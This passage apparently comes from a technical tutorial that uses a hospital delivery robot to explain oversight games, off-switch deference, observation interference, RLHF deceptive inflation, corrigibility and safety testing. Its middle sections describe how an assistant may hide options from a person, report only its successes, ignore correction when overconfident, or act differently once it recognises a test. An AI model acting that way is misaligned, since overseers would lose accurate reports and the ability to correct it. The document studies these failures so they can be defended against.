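The Borda count breaks the third condition, as the beeping trip showed. Majority votes on each pair of options can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose a porter can also carry the medicine, and the ward has three shifts of equal size. The first shift prefers fast over slow over porter, the second prefers slow over porter over fast, and the third prefers porter over fast over slow. Fast beats slow, slow beats the porter, and the porter beats fast, each by two shifts to one.

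Arrow's theorem does not apply to the original ward, where there are only two options and a majority vote meets every condition. It also covers only rules based solely on rankings. It does not cover the average or the rule about the worst-off, because they compare how much different people gain or how badly off they are. A hospital can avoid the theorem's result if it is willing to make such comparisons, but it has to defend them.

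### When the rule itself is in doubt

Suppose the manager gives a credence of 0.40 to majority rule, 0.35 to the highest average and 0.25 to protecting the worst-off. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. One response is to act on the most credible rule, which here means going fast even though the manager thinks going slowly is more likely to be right.

William MacAskill and other philosophers have defended maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each option gets a score under each moral view, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average. In the ward, going slowly is better by 3.4 according to the average and by 11 for the worst-off, which adds 0.35 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.94 in its favour. Going fast therefore wins only if its advantage under majority rule is more than about 9.9, but a majority of 60 to 40 has no natural size in those units. If the scores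 under each view are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, going slowly wins by 0.60 to 0.40. The method requires a common scale for moral views, just as the average requires one for people.

Bargaining does not require measuring the groups' payoffs on a common scale. In John Nash's solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without one. Here the two groups of staff bargain over x, the share of trips that will be fast. Those who want speed get 1 + 3x and those who want quiet get 3 − 13x. If the robot stays in the pharmacy unless they agree, both get 0 without a deal, and the product is greatest at x = 0, where no trips are fast. Even if each group's influence is proportional to its size, only about one trip in 200 is fast. Dividing the quiet group's payoffs by ten changes neither result. But if the majority, who want speed, get their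 way when talks fail, they have nothing to gain from a deal about the robot alone, and every trip is fast. The result therefore depends heavily on the fallback, which somebody has to choose.

In the moral parliament that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed, the bargaining is between moral views. Each view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates can trade support across many decisions. If the robot's speed were the only decision, the manager's parliament would vote 60 to 40 for going slowly. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) turns a similar idea into an algorithm called Nash voting. Each moral theory receives the same budget of votes and can use more of it on the decisions that are most important under that theory. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the largest total. The paper raises the concern that a theory could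 gain by creating high-stakes situations that exhaust its rivals' budgets.

Contractualists look for principles that people with different values could all accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that agreement through a fair process prevents one party from imposing its view on the others, and proposes approximations for cases where a full process would take too much time or computation. One way to apply this to the ward is to compare complaints. Going fast leaves each person who wants quiet 13 worse off, while going slowly leaves each person who wants speed only 3 worse off, so those who want quiet have the stronger objection. A real discussion might do better by adding an option, such as going slowly unless the medicine is urgent. It should also include the patients, who are trying to sleep and whom the staff survey left out.

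These approaches can work together, because a voting rule combines people's wishes, and a moral parliament can choose between voting rules. Someone must still pick the parliament's own rules. In practice, the ward manager should choose the rules openly, and the builder should store that choice separately from the robot's beliefs about what people want. The builder can also work out the plan under several rules and ask the manager only about cases where the results differ.

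An earlier paper, *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024), describes agents that cannot examine their own goals and have to infer what their designers intended. Two such agents may infer different intentions. If one is about to do something the other considers wrong, the other either blocks it or defers, depending on which of them it thinks is more likely to be right. Garcia expects the agent that is blocked or defers to learn from the other, but left the statistical model of who is right to future work and reported no experiments. The proposal also assumes that there is one intention to find. If one hospital robot has learned from staff who want speed and another from staff who want quiet, each may be right about its own teachers. The robots could share what they know and learn that the staff are split 60 to 40, but they still would not know how fast to drive.

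## Allowing for people and agents who see different things

Suppose the ward has agreed how fast the robot should drive. The night manager, who can stop the robot with a button, knows what the ward decided but cannot see the corridor. The robot can, but it may be unsure what the ward wants. A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge, which makes it harder to decide when the robot should wait for the manager, even if both want the same outcome.

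### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an assistance game with a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot wants U to be high but has only a probability distribution over it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0.

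Let the action be the ward's fast trip, with the slow trip left out to keep to one proposal.

| Robot's choice | Ward wants speed (0.6) | Ward wants quiet (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +4 | −10 | −1.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +4 | 0 | 2.4 |

A rational person who knows U allows the trip only when it is good, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of them is

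Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Here they are 2.4 and 4.0, so Δ is 2.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the value of perfect information, with the person's decision in place of a sensor.

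The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it gave "speed" a probability of 0.99, waiting would raise the average only from 3.86 to 3.96. Acting at once would then be better if the person answered wrongly more than about 2.5% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, the robot should still wait unless she is wrong more than 22% of the time. An overconfident robot therefore has a reason to ignore people who are usually right. Ignoring a person is sometimes sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

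*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the conditions the result depends on. The robot must have calibrated uncertainty, treat the person's decisions as informative, and have no other source for the same information. If it has another source, it may prefer to learn from that source and decide for itself. The paper also cites Carey's result that a robot with a wrong prior about the person's values or rationality can still resist correction.

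The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, because she knows U. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that even a robot that knows a person's wishes perfectly needs an off switch, since she may know a fact about the world that it doesn't. Their model leaves out the opposite case, in which the robot has seen a spill on the corridor floor and the manager has not.

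### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information. In its main example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code for the job is "legacy" code, written for version 1.0, or "modern" code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Both sides receive the payoff in the table if the code runs and 0 if it does not.

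| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. She expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from saying yes on version 1.0, so she refuses. She expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. Running it is worth 3, but when the AI always waited, the person refused because she feared a crash. Garber and colleagues show that this pair of policies does better than any other. A perfectly helpful AI may therefore act without asking, even when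 the person is perfectly rational.

The conflict disappears if the AI can say what it saw. It reports "legacy" or "modern" and waits, the person allows only the two good combinations, and the average is (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

That is an instance of a general result. An AI's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the state to what the person has observed. When they are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. The person doesn't need to know the whole state, only as much about it as the AI does. The same holds if the AI reports everything it has observed to the person, because the report makes its observations redundant. Conversely, if the person's observations are redundant given the AI's, the AI never needs to wait to act optimally.

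### How better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that the AI does not always wait more often as the person learns more. Their counterexample is a second version of the game, which has three equally likely system versions and two types of code.

| | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person sees only the first digit of the version number. The pair does best when the AI always waits and she agrees only on version 2.0, which averages 6/6 = 1. If the AI ran type A code without asking, the average would fall to 5/6.

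When she can see the full version number, she can allow type B code on version 1.1 and still refuse it on version 1.0. To do so she must know that the code is type B, and the AI can signal this by running type A code at once and waiting only for type B. The average reward for this policy rises to 8/6, or 4/3. Always waiting, which was the better policy before, would rise only to 7/6.

Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less, and so can letting it say a little more. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message turns an AI that always waits into one that almost never does. A builder who slightly improves the manager's display therefore cannot assume that the robot will defer more, although reporting everything relevant does make it optimal for the robot to always defer.

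All these results concern a single round in which both sides have the same payoffs and understand the structure of the game, the person is rational, and asking for her feedback carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise naturally. They relax one part of the model by considering a person who ignores what the AI's decision to wait might mean. Better information can still make the AI defer less in that case. It can also lower the average payoff, which it never does when both sides play optimally.

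### Requests that people do not read as warnings

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is damaged and the load will probably fall. The operator cannot see this and puts the probability of a hazard at 0.30. To her, the action is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so its expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

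If she treats the robot's request for review as routine, her estimate stays at +49 and she lets the action go ahead. The robot can predict that a request would take effort worth 100 and change nothing, so it proceeds with an action it knows to be dangerous. She would have stepped in if she had put the probability of a hazard above 0.34.

The failure disappears if the robot and its operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The request then makes her certain that there is a hazard, and she stops the action. Without this understanding, she learns about hazards only from accidents. Tong calculates that the understanding is worth 96 per proposal on average, although the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that she would object to the damage.

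A hospital robot that asks permission at every door has the same problem, because staff will learn to press "yes" without looking. Tong recommends making requests either credible or scarce. Agents may be able to learn when to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the agent and one as its overseer, and reduced safety violations in tool-use tasks.

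### When a helpful assistant shows a person less

An agent's actions can also change what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) asks whether an ideal assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever make her observations less informative. It defines an action as interfering with observations if another available action has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first by dropping detail or adding noise.

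An ideal assistant may interfere with what a person sees because it knows something it cannot tell her. In one example, a person is about to choose from a list of software versions. The assistant knows which ones will work with her other programs but has no way to tell her, so it removes the rest from the list. She learns less about what is available but picks a version that works. If the assistant can send her unlimited messages, at least one optimal pair of policies leaves the list intact.

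Whether the short list is less informative depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes only incompatible versions, she can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, but she couldn't tell this from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is never necessary when they judge the assistant's whole policy this way rather than one action at a time. The proof concerns optimal pairs of policies, so it assumes that she interprets what she sees correctly.

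A second reason to interfere is to find out what the person prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two similar computers, and the assistant will later have to choose between two very different ones for her. The assistant would learn more from her choice if she believed she was choosing between the very different ones. Unlimited messages in both directions remove this incentive to interfere because she can state her preference directly, but messages from the assistant alone do not, since she is the one with the missing information.

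The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, leaving her to value that setting at the average, 4. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual, because she often chooses wrongly when the right setting is worth only 1. With the summary she earns 3.93. The incentive to give her only the summary exists even when neither side has private information to share, so full communication does not remove it.

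In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chose one of five products, each with one feature that she could see and another that the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. When the assistant had private information and she chose almost at random, its best policy was to hide four of the five products, which made the choice for her. As in the off-switch game, an assistant that underestimates a person's judgement has a reason to take decisions away from her. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant is filtering what they see and letting them turn the filter off.

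### Training on what evaluators can see

An assistant that shares a person's reward often has good reason to reveal its failures. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the best assistant turns error logging back on so that the person can see whether an installation worked. Training an assistant on people's ratings can instead give it an incentive to hide its failures.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Let s be a complete run of the task, G(s) its true return and o(s) what she sees of it. She forms a belief B(s′ | o(s)) about which run took place and judges by the average return under that belief:

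G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. With unlimited data and no randomness in what she sees, it learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G, so it rewards policies for how good their results look to her.

Suppose the manager rates the hospital robot's difficult deliveries from its log. Half of them succeed, and each success is worth +6. A reported failure is worth −5, and an unreported one is worth −6 because nobody sends a replacement. If the log has no entry, the manager assigns probability h to an unreported failure and 1 − h to the robot never having set out, which is worth 0.

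| Robot's policy | True average | Average as the manager sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Report every failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report only successes | 0 | 3 − 3h |

At h = 0.5, the robot that reports only successes appears to earn 1.5, and training favours it. Honest reporting looks better only if h is above 5/6, so the manager would have to be very suspicious of missing entries.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: compared with a truly optimal policy, the trained one makes the evaluator overestimate its results more and looks better to her. The robot need not intend to deceive anyone. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which an agent makes the evaluator underestimate its work less but lowers the true return. Their example is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that when a policy that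 looks best is compared with one that is best, and neither is optimal by the other's standard, the one that looks best must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened determines what the evaluator sees.

A developer can try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by including her beliefs in the training model. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small cases with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Standard RLHF found it in none. Even with unlimited comparisons, the developer may be unable to determine the true return. If two outcomes always look the same to the evaluator, the developer can learn from her choices only their average value, weighted by her beliefs.

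Experiments with real language models offer some support for the theory. Lang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models developed misleading behaviour when evaluators saw only part of the work or had little time. The models in those studies are several generations old. The theory identifies an incentive that may persist in newer systems, but it does not predict how often current models act on it.

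### What the agent should report

A report should contain whatever could change the person's decision. In the File Deletion Game, one word is enough. The hospital robot should mention a spill, a failed delivery or a doubtful sensor reading, but it does not need to send the manager its camera feed. It should also say when it has not checked something, since people may otherwise assume there is no problem.

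Each request takes up people's attention. If that attention is worth c, an AI that reports the code type and always waits earns 2 − c. The AI that asks only about modern code earns 1.75 − c/2, because it asks half as often. Reporting and waiting every time is better only if c is below 0.5.

People should not judge the agent only by its own report. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many partial evaluations that take little effort with some complete ones that take much more. In the delivery example with h = 0.5, the manager would have to investigate more than two-thirds of the missing entries before honest reporting looked better. If an unreported failure scored −30 when the manager discovered it, investigating one in 13 would be enough. Both figures assume that investigations always reveal the truth and that the robot cannot influence them.

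### Who should decide

If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can decide. Otherwise, it is simplest to share the information before deciding. When there is no time to share it, the builder has to divide the decisions in advance. For example, the robot could choose its route around a spill, while staff decide whether noise is acceptable tonight.

In Austin, a remote helper's wrong answer overrode the Waymo car's correct reading of the school bus. A better rule would be to always obey an instruction to stop, but not to let permission to proceed override clear evidence of danger. Under that rule, the car would have stayed where it was and sent the helper the conflicting evidence.

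### Giving up return for reliable deference

If an agent waits only when waiting maximizes its expected return, its deference depends on its estimates. A designer can strengthen this deference by making the agent less certain of people's wishes than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much added uncertainty makes the agent less useful, and that its usefulness falls further when it has more actions to choose from.

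*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks the agent's objectives: waiting for the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of a higher objective. This agent always waits, whatever each side knows and even if the person makes mistakes. In the File Deletion Game without messages, it would earn 1 instead of 1.75.

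Nayebi proves that deference and benefit are logically independent, so an agent that always defers can still do harm. To show that his agent is beneficial on average, he assumes that a vigilant person stops it whenever her information suggests that stopping is better, and that switching it off is not harmful on average. The ranking also penalizes the agent for switching itself off, so it has to leave the person to deal with even an obvious danger. The truthfulness objective forbids false statements but not silence, so only the task objective gives the agent a reason to volunteer a warning.

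Giving up some return can be worthwhile because the calculation in favour of acting alone may be wrong. Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. Suppose the AI in their game misreads the code type one time in 20, and a crash is really worth −60 instead of −5. Running code that looks like legacy code without asking then averages 0.96, less than the average of 1 from always waiting. An AI that used the original table and assumed its reading was always right would still expect 1.75.

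The hospital robot's builder might accept a lower return wherever a mistake would be hard to undo. The robot could choose its own route and record the choice, since a wrong turn takes only minutes to correct. Before leaving medicine at an unattended desk, it should describe what it sees and wait for an answer. The manager's stop button should always work, even when the robot calculates that stopping is a mistake.

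## Combining the models and testing the agent before deployment

The hospital robot now has models of the door, the porters and what people on the ward want. A single trip can involve all three, and evidence about a porter may also be evidence about the ward, so the builder has to combine the models and test the result before anyone relies on it.

### One belief over everything hidden

The hidden part of the state is (w, t₁, …, tₙ, θ), where w represents the physical facts, tᵢ the type of agent i, and θ the value parameter. A joint belief b(w, t₁, …, tₙ, θ) assigns a probability to every combination. The robot updates this belief with the same predict and correct steps that it uses for its belief about one door.

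The combined model is difficult to use because of its size. With ten yes-or-no facts, three porters of four possible types each, and five hypotheses about what the ward values, there are 2¹⁰ × 4³ × 5 = 327,680 combinations. A fourth porter would raise that to about 1.3 million.

If the parts are independent, the joint belief is simply their product:

b(w, t₁, t₂, t₃, θ) = b(w₁) ⋯ b(w₁₀) × b(t₁) b(t₂) b(t₃) × b(θ)

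The robot then stores one number for each fact, three for each porter and four for the ward, which makes 23 in all. (The last probability in each group follows from the others, since they add up to 1.)

Independence fails when the parts have a common cause. In an emergency, for example, porters hurry and the ward wants speed. The true probabilities might be:

| | Ward wants speed | Ward wants quiet |
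|---|---|---|
| Yielding porter | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Hurried porter | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The totals match the robot's usual figures, 0.7 for a yielding porter and 0.6 for "speed". If a porter then neither slows down nor gives way, a robot using this table raises the probability that the ward wants speed to 0.87, while a robot that assumes independence leaves it at 0.60. Going fast is better than going slowly when this probability is above 0.81, so if nobody is free to answer a question, the first robot goes fast and the second goes slowly. If the emergency explains the whole link, the repair is small. The builder adds "emergency" as another fact and keeps one set of 23 numbers for each case, plus the probability of an emergency, which makes 47 numbers in total.

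Observations can also link parts that started out independent. Suppose a porter stops at the door if it is locked or if he is making room for the robot, and otherwise walks through. When he stops, the probability that the door is locked rises from 0.4 to 0.49, and the probability that he is making room rises from 0.7 to 0.85. If the robot then sees that the door is open, he must have been making room, but a robot that stored the two probabilities separately would keep the second at 0.85. A particle filter preserves such links because each particle holds a value for every part, though 1,000 particles can cover only a small share of the 327,680 possible combinations.

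### Scoring the probabilities

A builder should test the robot's probabilities before testing its choices, because a robot with a bad belief can still choose well for a while. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster gets the best average score on either by stating the true probability.

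Take seven nights on which the camera read "locked" twice in the same glare, and the door was in fact locked on six.

| Robot | Forecast of "locked" | Brier if locked | Brier if open | Average Brier | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the glare twice | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 0.964 | 0.138 | 0.589 |
| Allows for the glare | 0.863 | 0.019 | 0.745 | 0.122 | 0.410 |
| Ignores the camera | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.331 | 0.858 |

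Allowing for the glare improves the Brier score by 11% and the log score by 30%. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and it is infinite if something happens that the robot had given zero probability. It is therefore better for detecting confident mistakes where they are dangerous, although one bad night can dominate the average. The robot that ignores the camera always forecasts 0.4, which is perfectly calibrated over all nights, but it does worst because both scores also depend on how well the forecasts distinguish between nights.

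Seven nights are too few to judge a real robot, but 100 such forecasts would usually expose the double counting. The builder should score forecasts of porters' actions separately from forecasts about doors, because accurate door forecasts could otherwise mask errors in the model of people. Logs don't record θ, the ward's wishes, so the builder can score only predictions of what staff say or do.

### Disturbing one thing at a time

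A stress test is most useful if the builder has worked out beforehand what a sound robot would do. These tests each disturb the camera in a different way:

| Test | Sound response | Faulty response |
|---|---|---|
| Hide: cover the camera | Keeps 0.4 and takes the long route (7.0 minutes) | Treats no reading as "open" and takes the short route (8.0) |
| Delay: supply an "open" reading from eight hours ago | Moves back to 0.37 and looks again (6.0) | Keeps 0.07 and takes the short route (7.7) |
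| Corrupt: make the camera right only 60% of the time | Stops relying on it and takes the long route (7.0) | Goes on trusting it (7.5) |

The robot can detect the corrupted camera because, after an "open" reading, it expects to find the door locked on 7% of trips but will find it locked on 31%.

Next, the builder can change how the other agents behave. Suppose a porter gives way at 20 meetings in a row and then never again. A robot that assumes types are fixed becomes so sure he will give way that it starts to wait only after he has blocked it 15 times, for a minute each time. If the robot allows a 1% chance that his type changes between meetings, it starts to wait after two blocked meetings.

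To test how the robot handles values, the builder needs cases in which people's wishes conflict, to check that it applies the rule the manager chose. One case is rarely enough to distinguish the rules. If 60% of staff want speed, a robot chooses "fast" only if it follows majority vote. If 90% want speed, a robot that maximizes the average also chooses "fast", but one that seeks the best outcome for the worst-off still chooses "slow". The robot's choices in the two cases show which of the three rules it is following.

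Tests should include easy cases as well as hard ones. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) cites simulations in which AI drivers handled a difficult situation but failed an easier version with fewer vehicles. Passing the worst case therefore does not guarantee that such an agent will handle easier ones, though engineers often assume it does.

### Finding the model at fault

If the robot performs badly, the builder can reveal one hidden fact at a time and see how much its results improve. For the robot as designed so far, the comparison looks like this:

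| Fact revealed | Without it | With it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the door is locked | 6.16 minutes | 5.20 minutes | 58 seconds |
| The porter's type | 12.9 seconds lost | 8.7 seconds lost | 4 seconds |
| What the ward wants | Reward of 3.1 | Reward of 3.6 | 0.5 |

A better lock sensor would save far more time than a better model of porters. The ward's row is in units of reward instead of seconds, so someone has to decide how many seconds each unit is worth.

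The improvement alone does not show that a model is wrong, because even a perfect model cannot supply missing information. With the corrupted camera, the robot averages 7.5 minutes. It would average 7.0 if it knew the camera's true accuracy and 5.2 if it knew the state of the lock. The wrong accuracy figure therefore accounts for about half a minute, and reducing the other 1.8 minutes would require a better sensor.

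Testers can make the same comparison for an LLM agent by writing the hidden fact into its instructions, as NormGym did with hidden norms.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails on a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1/1,000, that chance falls to 5% after 2,995 runs. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to make the same claim.

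At 20 trips a night, the hospital robot needs 150 nights to make 3,000 trips. These may amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent runs, because trips on the same night share the same staff, doors and lighting. The method is impractical for rarer failures. Sifakis puts the target for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To demonstrate that rate, one robot would have to run for some 34,000 years without a failure.

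Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They say its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That bound holds with 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take three million miles without an intervention. They add that the inference may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Porters in the hospital may likewise change their behavior once they learn that the robot always stops. Updating the language model behind an agent also invalidates the claim, because the tests were run on a different agent.

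Redundancy can reduce the testing needed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. For example, if two detectors each miss one person in 100 independently, both would miss the same person one time in 10,000. Testers could establish each detector's rate with 300 runs without a miss, whereas testing the pair together would take 30,000. But if a tenth of one detector's misses come from glare that also makes the other miss, both will miss about one person in 900.

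Finally, the test statistics apply to deployment only if the agent behaves the same way in both. An AI system could recognise a test by features that deployment lacks, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this is hard to rule out by testing alone.

### When to ask

Tests will miss some situations, so the agent also needs a rule for recognising doubt while it works. It can compare the expected payoff of asking with that of acting without asking. With the ward's rewards, and if asking takes attention worth 0.5, the robot should ask whenever its probability of "speed" is between 0.17 and 0.96. If the payoffs when the ward wants quiet were −1 and +0.3 instead of −10 and +3, the upper limit would fall to 0.62.

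This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, which an LLM may not supply. Conformal prediction works without them. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that plan with an LLM. One of their examples is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. In its simplest form, their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

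1. The LLM writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the LLM gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Beforehand, the builder collects N example scenarios with known right answers and records for each the score 1 − (confidence in the right answer).
3. The builder picks an acceptable error rate ε and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, becomes the limit q. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st score.
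4. At work, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If q is 0.7 and the LLM gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks for help. For tasks with several steps, the builder scores each example by its least confident step. Ren and colleagues found that the method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives they tried.

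On average, the kept options then include the right answer in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios, even if the LLM's confidence is unreliable, which only makes the robot ask more often. But the new scenarios must come from the same source as the examples, and the person must answer correctly. Because the guarantee is an average, a robot that meets a 15% error limit might make all its errors with metal bowls. All errors also count equally, whether they cause a microwave fire or a cold lunch, unless the builder chooses a different ε for dangerous tasks.

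Later proposals apply the threshold to the chance of harm instead of the chance of a mistake, so they need a model that can predict harm.

### Safety cases built on a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of designs with three parts "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes the effects of the agent's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the agent meets the specification according to the model. For the hospital robot, the model could be its POMDP. The specification might be that the chance of knocking someone over is below one in a million per trip, and the verifier would be a program that proves the robot's policy stays below that limit.

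Proofs are attractive because they can cover cases nobody has tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

The proof is only as reliable as the model. If the model has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, that the property holds in reality.

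In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what an agent can guarantee when it does not know which model is right. They propose that it follow the most cautious model that is still plausible. Suppose the robot is about to nudge a trolley out of its way.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley is empty | 0.90 | 0.001 |
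| The trolley is loaded | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Someone is crouching behind it | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The average chance of harm is 1.7%. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.05, it drops the crouching-person theory and gives an estimate of 5%, while with α = 0.01 it keeps all three theories and gives 60%.

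Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is never below the true chance of harm, provided α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. This guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, so it does not cover a misspecified model. A long list also makes the robot very cautious. If the 327,680 combinations in the joint belief have equal prior probabilities and δ is 5%, α must be below about one in 6.6 million, and the robot must consider almost every combination it has not ruled out.

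An experiment showed the same tension. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a limit. With a very small α, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With a medium α, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let many episodes end in explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion.

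The records of harm are another weak point. While the log works, the theories "harm occurred" and "the log recorded harm" predict the same data, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. If α is small enough, the robot keeps both theories, and it can then avoid tampering with the log if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the risk that the predictor itself might acquire goals and distort its answers to serve them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose a "Scientist AI" whose training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. Its training data record most text as "someone claimed x", so that it learns to explain what people say rather than imitate them. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too far above what it would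 be if the system stayed silent.

The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming such predictors are rare among all possible ones and training does not steer towards them. It judges danger by what the available data support, which may differ from the truth, so the proof does not cover honest mistakes. For example, if nothing in the data suggests that people crouch behind trolleys, an honest predictor will predict that the nudge is safe even when someone is there.

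### Where the programmes stand

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, the Montreal non-profit behind Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The paper gives requirements for the step that turns text into "someone claimed x", but no finished algorithm. In July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero will use to train and evaluate core parts of the system (LawZero, 2026).

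The British research agency ARIA funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme set out to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems because general models had improved so quickly that many of the abilities it needed would soon arrive anyway.

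In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and will start with cybersecurity, where verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But a computer program is much easier to model exactly than a hospital corridor, so success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that the approach would work in the corridor.

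### Can a model cover an open world?

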